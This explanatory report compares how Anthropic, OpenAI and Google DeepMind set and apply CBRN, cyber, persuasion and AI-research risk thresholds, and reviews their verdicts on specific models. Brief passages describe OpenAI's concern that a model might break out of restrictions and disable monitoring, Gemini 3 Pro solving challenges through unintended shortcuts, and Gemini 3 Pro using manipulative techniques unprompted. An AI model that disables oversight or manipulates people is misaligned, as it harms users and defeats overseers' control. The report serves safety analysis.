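Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was the first model it assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, a summary of that section of the system card, reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The model could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time.

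In a trial in which people wrote virology protocols, the control group averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best group with Mythos Preview averaged 0.68. Protocols written with the model contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The best group's score was about 2.5 times the control group's, almost the same ratio as in the planning trial of Claude Opus 4. Because the tasks were different, the similar ratios do not mean that the two models were equally helpful.

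Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the long virology tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. Claude Opus 4 had passed that threshold on only one task. More than a dozen experts also tested Mythos Preview and gave its uplift a median rating of 2 out of 4. They found it a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2, citing its weaknesses in strategic judgement and in telling workable approaches from unworkable ones.

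Anthropic had moved from being unable to rule out CBRN-3 to finding that a model had probably crossed CB-1, even though CB-1 is defined more narrowly. The change in wording cannot explain the firmer finding, which probably reflects improvement in the models. But the finding also had smaller consequences for Anthropic than it would have had in early 2025, because the ASL-3 safeguards were already in place. Under the new policy, Anthropic puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk.

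The companies also treated saved time differently. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and judged that this was not enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. Anthropic counted saved time towards its finding that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. Mythos Preview's answers were specific, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's lacked detail, but the thresholds also differed. An expert who saves several weeks is not necessarily more likely to succeed, so a threshold based on significant help can take those weeks into account more easily than one based on expected harm.

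### A change to the upper threshold

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy. To meet the definition, a model must now be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities.

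The current text of CB-2 defines the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For novel weapons, this settles whether early chatbots belong in the baseline, which CBRN-3 had left open. The harm requirement became easier to meet, since the weapon now only has to be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But the model has to provide more help than before, because replacing a leading specialist is more demanding than significantly helping a team.

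Anthropic called the change a clarification. It said its earlier arguments for placing models below CB-2 would still work under the new definition, in a passage of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. ConductAtlas, which monitors changes in companies' terms, noted that Anthropic had made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

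Even if Anthropic is right, its argument does not show that the threshold stayed the same, because any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one. The real test is a model that falls below the new threshold but might have reached the old one.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, may be such a model. Anthropic judged it to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the February definition of CB-2, which referred to significantly helping threat actors. Mythos 5 might still have fallen below the February threshold if the weapons in question could not do far more damage than COVID-19, and Anthropic's statement does not establish whether they could.

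The verdict affected the safeguards less than it might have. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* reported that Anthropic introduced protections for both thresholds, although it had found that the model met only CB-1. The article argued that gaps in measurement bias verdicts towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would favour caution instead. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are such levels, but the change in verdict between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro shows that a company can move a warning level too.

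Anthropic reached the same pair of verdicts on Claude Opus 5 in July and, later in the year, on Claude Mythos 5.1. It said Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access version, the same biological safeguards as before.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the verdict on CB-2 depended mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts worked with the model. These testers found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. These weaknesses are relevant, but outsiders would find it hard to repeat the tests or to say how much the model would have to improve to change the verdict.

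### How the scales compare in 2026

Google DeepMind kept its CBRN critical capability level (CCL) in version 3.1 of its framework, issued in April 2026, and added a "tracked capability level" below it. The new level covers models that give attackers with low or medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. A model at this level needs mitigations, and a governance body must accept the remaining risk before release, but the company does not have to write a safety case. The tracked level may be closer to OpenAI's High than the CCL is, since High does not require severe harm either.

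| | CB-1 (Anthropic) | High (OpenAI) | CBRN uplift 1 (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the wording | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Actor | People with basic technical backgrounds | People with a basic relevant technical background | Low to medium resourced actors |
| Baseline | Not stated in the threshold | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
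| Weapons | Non-novel chemical and biological | Known chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | No scale in the threshold | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| A verdict under this wording | Claude Mythos 5.1: at CB-1, below CB-2 | GPT-5.5 Instant: High | Gemini 3 Pro: below the alert threshold (version 3.0, same wording) |

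Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since released newer models, which the verdicts in their columns do not cover. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* includes a card for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. After Gemini 3 Pro, Google kept its CBRN mitigations active for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

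The wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds has become more similar. Both companies' lower thresholds now cover only known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and leave novel ones to their upper thresholds. Anthropic has also moved closer to Google DeepMind by adding a condition about harm, but Anthropic's condition concerns the harm a weapon could do, while Google DeepMind's concerns the harm expected after accounting for likely failures. In the first row of the invented example, a larger weapon could meet Anthropic's condition even if too few attackers succeeded to meet Google DeepMind's.

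The security requirements have also converged. For CBRN uplift 1, Google DeepMind now recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to protect against many of the same attackers.

The companies' conclusions, however, have diverged. In August 2025, none of the three could rule out that one of its models had reached the relevant threshold. Anthropic has since concluded that its models have the capability described in CB-1, and OpenAI has extended High to its faster models, while Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below even its warning line. Google DeepMind's new definition accounts for part of this difference, so the difference does not show how much less capable Gemini 3 Pro was.

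## Cyber thresholds and verdicts

The companies' 2025 cyber verdicts did not even appear to match. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 below High. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold but neither of the company's cyber CCLs. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for judging Claude Opus 4.

The CBRN thresholds all describe a model helping a person towards a weapon, but the cyber thresholds share no such criterion. OpenAI's is based on how much of an attack a model can automate. Google DeepMind's was first based on how much cheaper the model makes an attack, and later on how much harm would follow.

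### What each company counts as dangerous

| Company | Level | Wording | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High (April 2025) | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Automation |
| OpenAI | Critical (April 2025) | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Automation of new kinds of attack |
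| Google DeepMind | Cyber Autonomy Level 1 (version 2.0) | Can "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on organisations with "a limited security posture" | Cost |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber Uplift Level 1 (version 2.0) | Significant help with high-impact attacks, cutting their cost by "an order of magnitude or more" | Cost |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber Uplift Level 1 (versions 3.0 and 3.1) | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Expected harm |
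| Anthropic | Cyber Operations (policy 2.2) | Can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | No threshold set |

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened target is a system that its owner has taken care to secure.

OpenAI uses "High" for different kinds of ability in biology and cybersecurity. Novices and the tools of 2021 are central to its biological threshold, but its cyber threshold mentions neither. A model that did most of an expert hacker's work could be High in cybersecurity even if it didn't help beginners, whereas one that only taught beginners to attack could fall short because it wouldn't automate the attack.

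OpenAI worries that automation would upset the balance between attackers and defenders by multiplying the attacks that already happen. It also worries that a model able to work alone for long periods and break out of its restrictions might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk. A High rating in cybersecurity, unlike a High rating in biology, therefore requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend) before OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company.

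Google DeepMind's tenfold cost reduction is the only figure in any of these definitions, and it is hard to reach. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, and a model does the phases that make up 80% of the cost for free. The attacker still pays $200,000, so the cost has fallen only fivefold. To reach the threshold, the model would have to eliminate 90% of the cost. A model could therefore automate most of an attack, and perhaps remove what OpenAI would call a bottleneck, without reaching Uplift Level 1.

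Version 3.0 replaced the tenfold reduction with expected harm, as it did for CBRN. It is hard to tell whether this raised or lowered the cyber threshold. A fivefold reduction could now meet it if many more criminals can find $200,000 than $1 million, while a tenfold reduction might not if defenders stop nearly all the extra attacks.

Google DeepMind still considers cost when it measures risk. For its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and the company estimated how much of that phase AI might automate. The new version also dropped Autonomy Level 1, so attacks on poorly defended organisations now count only if they contribute to harm at a severe scale.

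### How Anthropic treated cyber without a threshold

Anthropic's list of capabilities that it thought needed significant investigation and might require safeguards beyond ASL-2 had only one entry, Cyber Operations. The company said it was unclear what threshold or safeguards would be appropriate. It added that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary by the time models had the capability, for example because defenders could use the same skills.

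Anthropic promised to consult experts, to consider giving users different levels of access, and to test models before or after deployment. It did not have to apply ASL-3, however high a model's cyber results were. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of biological risks.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 nevertheless uses the labels informally. It describes "ASL-3" cyber capabilities as those that could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite attackers run more operations at once. "ASL-4" capabilities could substantially help sophisticated state attackers, or let a state with few resources operate at the level of the best state attackers. The labels make these descriptions easy to mistake for thresholds.

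One of Anthropic's two ASL-3 scenarios is an increase in ordinary cyberattacks. Anthropic estimated that a typical attack on a large firm costs millions or tens of millions of dollars, and that the worldwide direct cost of attacks is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If the total were $500 billion, a 40% rise in ordinary attacks would add $200 billion a year, which would fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Uplift Level 1 concerns "high impact" attacks, so many small attacks fit it less well.

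All three companies give weight to defensive uses, which helps explain why they found cyber thresholds harder to set than biological ones. A model that finds a flaw can help exploit or repair it. Google DeepMind cites automated defence as a reason not to recommend tighter security for a model at its cyber CCL, even though well-resourced states might want to steal such a model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of agreement. It describes an emerging consensus on two thresholds. One is for significant help to people with little cyber expertise, and the other is for attacks that an AI system carries out alone from start to finish.

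The three companies' wording gives little support to the first of these. Neither OpenAI's High nor any of Google DeepMind's levels mentions inexperienced attackers, and Anthropic mentions them only in its informal description of ASL-3. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison also lists Cyber Operations beside the other companies' thresholds, although Anthropic explicitly declined to set a threshold for it in its policy. The Forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what "significant" help is or what counts as good security. OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened targets" is similarly unclear, since one tester may consider a system well secured and another may consider it weak.

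### The results of 2025

Most of the tests were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated system or solve a security puzzle to get a hidden piece of text. Anthropic and Google DeepMind count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a set number of attempts.

| Model | Test set | Challenges solved | Attempts at each challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
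| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Five categories, added together | 23 of 29 easy, 5 of 15 medium, 3 of 14 hard | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Cybench, a public benchmark | 22 of 39 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Autonomous attacks | 73 of 76 easy, 13 of 13 medium, 3 of 13 hard | 10 (20 for medium) |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Key skills | 6 of 8 easy, 17 of 28 medium, 4 of 12 hard | 50 for hard, 32 to 46 for the rest |
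| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Part of Cybench | 18 of 35 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Key skills, hard only | 11 of 12 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | New end-to-end attacks | 0 of 13 | Not given separately |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each solved between a fifth and a third of its developer's hard challenges, but these results are weak evidence of which model was better at hacking. Google DeepMind counts a challenge as hard if it is at the level of an experienced professional, and Anthropic if it would take a person well over four hours. The two companies also used different challenges and different numbers of attempts.

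Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had reached neither CCL because it still struggled with the hardest challenges, which most resembled real attacks. The autonomous tests were relevant to Autonomy Level 1, but they could not rule out Uplift Level 1, since a model might help a human attacker in phases the tests did not cover. The key skills tests filled some of that gap by covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Deep Think remained at the alert threshold for Uplift Level 1, which the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached first, so Google DeepMind tested it more often.

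Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not show catastrophically risky cyber capabilities. It gave most weight to challenges set in networks of several machines, because they most resemble real operations. Claude Opus 4 solved two of the four, and a Claude 4 model was the first Claude model to solve such a challenge unassisted. *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 had become better at changing its approach when one failed, but still had trouble keeping to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles.

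This was a verdict of a kind, but without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell what result would have reversed it. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 explains that Anthropic ran only some of its cyber tests because its policy set no formal threshold for them.

The scores are also less reliable than they look. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges (56%). In August, it reported 16 of 35 (46%) for the same model. The smaller set cannot explain the whole drop. Cybench has only 40 challenges, so the August set could have left out at most five of the 39 used in May, but the model solved six fewer. At least one result must also have changed. Given this variation, the improvement from 16 to 18 with Claude Opus 4.1 is too small to mean much.

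Anthropic and its outside partner, Irregular, give different totals for the number of challenges in the wider tests. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Claude Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 25. The categories in Anthropic's system card add up to the same numbers of successes, but out of 58. Claude Opus 4's success rate is therefore either 65% or 53%, depending on which total is right.

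OpenAI took a precautionary approach to biology that summer but not to cybersecurity. The cyber threshold requires more than helping novices, which was the concern in biology. To treat ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI would have had to think that the model might automate cyber operations, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, on a scale that removed a real bottleneck.

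### What happens when a model outgrows its test

By November 2025, Google DeepMind's hard challenges had become too easy. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It solved two of the 11 using unintended shortcuts, but the company's experts counted both because the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and the model could probably have solved them properly.

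Part of the rise could come from how the company ran the tests. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a challenge on any one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*N*.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected score on 12 such challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2 |
| 30 | 45% | 5 |
| 50 | 64% | 8 |
| 75 | 78% | 9 |
| 100 | 87% | 10 |

The model is equally capable in every row, but its score rises from 2 to 10. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and Deep Think had 50. Gemini 3 Pro could also take more steps per attempt and use extra tools, including web search. Google DeepMind acknowledged that these changes rule out a strict comparison with older models and said it cared more about measuring the newest model accurately.

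Still, most of the improvement is probably real. The 2.5 models solved only about half as many challenges as Gemini 3 Pro, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro had more attempts (100).

Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 out of 12, which put it past the alert threshold but did not establish whether it had reached the CCL. The old challenges each test one difficult task, such as exploiting a known flaw, while a real attack requires many such tasks in succession. A model that nearly always passes the old set might be just good enough for a real attack or far better.

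Google DeepMind had expected this and had worked with an outside firm on 13 harder challenges, each simulating a whole attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The company took this preliminary result to confirm that the model was below the CCL.

The verdict therefore depended on whether the new, harder test set was ready in time, as well as on the model's abilities. With only the old set, Google DeepMind would have had little basis for ruling out the CCL, and its own rules would have pointed towards "cannot rule out being at the CCL", the designation that Deep Think received for CBRN.

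The verdict may still be right. Whole attacks are closer to what the CCL describes than isolated tasks are, so the new challenges are better evidence. But a score of zero is as hard to interpret as a nearly perfect one. A model that completes each of four stages half the time would finish the whole attack in only one attempt in 16 (0.5⁴), and a modest improvement to 70% at each stage would raise that to about one in four. Google DeepMind did not report how many stages Gemini 3 Pro completed, so the model might have failed at the start of every attack or come within one step of finishing several.

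The sample of 13 attacks is also small. If Gemini 3 Pro could carry out a fifth of all attacks of this kind, it would have about a 5.5% chance of failing all 13 in a random selection (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The result makes a success rate much above a fifth unlikely, but the CCL depends on expected harm, and Google DeepMind has not published the success rate at which that harm would become severe.

Under version 3.1, if a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges it to be still far from the CCL, the company may also update the threshold. That makes sense when a test has become too easy, but a later model could then be better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and still fall below the alert threshold.

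### OpenAI's first High in cybersecurity

OpenAI warned the public before its first High cyber verdict. In November 2025, it described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and said it expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". The next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had significantly stronger cyber capabilities, but the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* also placed it below High.

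OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model, released on 5 February 2026, as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, as it had done for ChatGPT agent in biology. In both fields, it applied the label about three months after saying that its models were close to High.

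The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). His wording suggests an established finding.

The safeguards included training the model to refuse, automated monitoring, and "trusted access", which reserves the more advanced capabilities for approved users. Trusted access suits cybersecurity because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, so blocking a request for everyone would also block defenders.

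Google DeepMind's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, again reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* quotes the model card, which reports more cyber capability than Gemini 3 Pro had. Google DeepMind kept its cyber mitigations in place.

OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's alert threshold therefore had similar effects. Each company released a model with added protections against cyber misuse while doubting or denying that it had the capability the threshold describes. Their formal positions differ more, since OpenAI treated its model as though it had crossed the threshold, while Google DeepMind found that its model had not.

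### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took the most drastic step of the three companies in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive use.

By then the public benchmark, Cybench, was no longer informative. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber part of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic used, on the first attempt. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had done the same. According to AI World, the hardest tasks had taken teams of human experts nearly 25 hours, and Anthropic had already called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" when it released Opus 4.6.

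Other evidence showed a difference between models with identical Cybench scores. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in simulated multi-step attacks and found it an improvement on earlier models. OODA Loop republished the assessment as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AI World wrote that the model had reportedly found thousands of serious flaws in real software by itself, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

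On OpenAI's scale, that would be strong evidence for High. Finding thousands of serious flaws without human help comes close to automating the discovery of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", although High also requires the model to exploit them. It would even raise the question of whether the model had reached Critical, which covers a model that can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems. OpenAI commits to halting the development of a Critical model, a commitment that Anthropic's 2025 policy did not match for cyber capabilities.

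Anthropic controlled who could use the model rather than what they could ask it. Its classifiers detected risky cyber requests but did not block them, because the users were trusted defenders. For general releases of later models with strong cyber capabilities, the company planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk requests that could serve either attack or defence. Its May 2025 policy had already raised the possibility of tiered access and phased release. Anthropic was able to act on this without a threshold, but outsiders could not have predicted from the policy which model would first need such measures.

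| Company | Model | Cyber decision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | High as a precaution; advanced capabilities for trusted users |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold reached; CCL not reached; mitigations kept |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Access for selected defenders only |

These decisions are not a ranking of the models, because each company judged its own model with its own tests. Anthropic's choice was the most restrictive, but it concerned a later model with a record of finding flaws in real software.

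The AI Security Institute offers a more consistent measure because it runs the same simulations on successive models. *It was in the system card*, by the blogger onyxdigital, quotes the institute's July 2026 finding that an early version of Claude Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5. The institute judged Claude Opus 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. Simulations like these can overstate a model's chances because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they may have no defenders fighting back.

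That finding would count differently on each scale. It would not by itself make the model High, because weakly secured networks are not OpenAI's "reasonably hardened targets". It comes close to Google DeepMind's old Autonomy Level 1, which concerned organisations with limited security, but to reach that level the model would also have to break into the network. Under Google DeepMind's current definition, the finding would matter only if such attacks added up to severe harm. Version 3.1 added a tracked capability level for less severe CBRN attacks, but there is no equivalent for cyberattacks.

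## Risks one developer tracked and another did not

The three companies treated several risks differently in 2025, including cybersecurity. The table shows how they covered seven areas between May and August, when they published their assessments of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threshold, with tests | Threshold, with tests | Threshold, with tests |
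| Chemical weapons | Threshold, but no tests of its own | Threshold, with biological tests as the indicator | Threshold, with multiple-choice questions and outside testers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold, with unpublished tests by a US agency | Research only | Threshold, with open-ended questions |
| Cyberattacks | Tests without a threshold | Threshold, with tests | Threshold, with tests |
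| Automated AI research | Threshold, with tests | Threshold, with tests | Threshold, with tests |
| Misalignment | Tests without a threshold | Research only | Threshold, with tests |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Outside the framework since April | Outside the framework until September |

None of the three frameworks covered persuasion that summer, so no finding about it could have led to a verdict. OpenAI treated nuclear and radiological weapons only as a research area, and Anthropic tested cyber capabilities without setting a threshold for them. All three companies had a threshold that covered chemical weapons, but none tested its models as thoroughly on chemistry as on biology. The gap in chemical testing is the easiest to miss, because a verdict on "CBRN" suggests that all four kinds of weapon were tested.

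### What a missing verdict means

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous in some area. A thorough test catches 80% of dangerous models. A rough test, perhaps one designed for a neighbouring field, catches 30%. Both tests also wrongly flag 10% of safe models.

| What the company did (invented figures) | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Ran the thorough test, and the model passed | 2.4% |
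| Ran the rough test, and the model passed | 8% |
| Ran no test | 10% |

For the thorough test, the calculation is (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%. Without a test, the estimate stays at 10%, and passing the rough test hardly changes it.

Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind considers the severe risk from a model acceptable if the model reaches no CCL, because such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. This reasoning applies only to areas that have a CCL. Google DeepMind's August 2025 verdicts on Deep Think were therefore not evidence that the model was bad at manipulating people.

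A version of a model can also go without a separate assessment. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected that the April framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. OpenAI says that a model derived from one below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly.

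### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for deciding which risks to track. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, with thresholds and regular tests, if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to harm that meets OpenAI's definition of severe.
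- **Net new:** the same kind of attacker could not cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 or so.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Failing the "severe" criterion is some evidence that a risk is small, but a risk that fails the "measurable" criterion could still be enormous and merely hard to test for. Requiring measurability is practical, because a threshold is of little use if OpenAI cannot tell when a model reaches it. But it also means that OpenAI reaches no verdict on some of the least understood risks.

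Anthropic describes how it chose which risks to track more loosely, saying it drew on commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters and discussions with other companies. Google DeepMind chose the areas where its early research suggested severe risks were most likely to arise.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI gives two main reasons for keeping nuclear weapons as a research category. Building one requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. The secrecy also prevents anyone from fully studying the problem outside a classified setting. The physical obstacles suggest that the risk from a model is low, but the secrecy only makes that risk harder for OpenAI to measure.

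Both reasons apply less well to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI said its nuclear work also informs its work on these weapons, but that it would prioritize nuclear risks because they are likely to be much more severe. This lower priority could matter because the unreleased model that Gupta and colleagues tested gave material uplift only for radiological weapons.

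OpenAI builds safeguards against dangerous questions about nuclear and radiological weapons, and it tests whether its models refuse to answer them. But a model that refuses all nuclear questions might still be able to answer them.

Anthropic left tests of its models' nuclear knowledge to the National Nuclear Security Administration because the agency has access to classified information, and the two use the results to develop safeguards together. The agency can probably judge this knowledge better than any company could, but outsiders have no results they could use to judge Claude Opus 4 themselves.

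Google DeepMind ran its own tests for both kinds of weapon and, by the time of Gemini 3 Pro, published brief findings on each. If all three companies had assessed the same model, OpenAI would have published no conclusion about nuclear risk, Anthropic would have published a conclusion without the nuclear evidence, and Google DeepMind would have published a conclusion with a short description of the evidence.

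### Chemical weapons

OpenAI uses biological tests to gauge chemical weapons risk, which works as long as a model's ability in chemistry does not exceed its ability in biology. A model dangerous in chemistry but mediocre in biology could be rated below High. The problem is smaller once a model is rated High, because OpenAI has promised to build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats.

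Anthropic relied on government institutes for its view of chemical risks because it was prioritizing biology. It had some mitigations for chemical risks, but the real-time classifiers it called central to its ASL-3 deployment protections still covered only biological weapons at launch.

Google DeepMind left open-ended chemical testing of Deep Think to outside testers, but by November its own red-teaming of Gemini 3 Pro included chemistry.

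A company with limited time for testing will probably prevent more harm by looking at biology first, because a chemical weapon cannot spread from person to person. The priority given to biology also made the three companies' 2025 verdicts more comparable than their thresholds, since all three verdicts depended mostly on evidence about biology.

### Persuasion and harmful manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, with a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and did not keep it even as a research category.

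OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria, given its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, studied how persuasive its models were, and supported standards and state laws on tracing the origin of digital content. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI also cited its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying and its investigations into misuse.

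Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he agreed that persuasion partly requires a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI, and he quoted the old Critical level in reply. I think he is right about that level, because a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests could cause severe harm on any reasonable definition. OpenAI's argument works better for a model that is only somewhat more persuasive than a human campaigner, since such a model might cause harm slowly and in ways that are hard to measure in deaths or financial losses.

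Anthropic left persuasion out for a different reason. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

Google DeepMind also regarded the research as immature, but in September 2025 it added an exploratory CCL for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale. Google DeepMind also expected the harm to come slowly and society to be able to defend itself. It took this as a reason to recommend only RAND's security level 2, whereas under OpenAI's fifth criterion the same expectation would count against tracking the risk at all.

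Google DeepMind then tested Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in a study of 610 people in the UK, whom it recruited through the online platform Prolific:

- A control group of 189 people read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position.
- The other 421 talked with a chatbot. The company had instructed the chatbot to persuade them of a position and had given it manipulative techniques that it could use.
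- Participants rated their opinion before and after. The company also recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

The company compared the groups using odds ratios. If 20 in 100 flashcard readers signed a petition, the odds of signing would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 30 in 100 chatbot users signed, the odds would be 30 to 70, or about 0.43, and the odds ratio would be about 1.7.

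On most measures, both models had a significantly different effect from the flashcards, and Google DeepMind concluded that the models were more effective at manipulation than this non-AI baseline. It found no significant difference between the two models, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. In a separate test, which used simulated conversations as well as logs from the study, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when it had not been asked to persuade. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made Gemini 3 Pro more effective.

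The study shows that the models could change some people's minds, but it is weaker evidence about the CCL. Signing a petition is a much smaller step than the high-stakes decisions the CCL covers, and somebody who talks to a chatbot for months might be affected more than a study participant. Google DeepMind did not say how large an effect would have triggered an alert. Still, it could report a verdict on manipulation in November 2025, while Anthropic and OpenAI had no threshold on which to base one.

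### Automated AI research

All three companies had thresholds for models that speed up AI research, and each company had two:

| Company | Less demanding threshold | More demanding threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI R&D-4: does the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerates the growth of effective training compute |
| OpenAI | High: has the effect of giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Critical: fully automates AI research, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth for several months |
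| Google DeepMind (version 2.0) | Uplift 1: substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Autonomy 1: fully automates AI research at a competitive cost |

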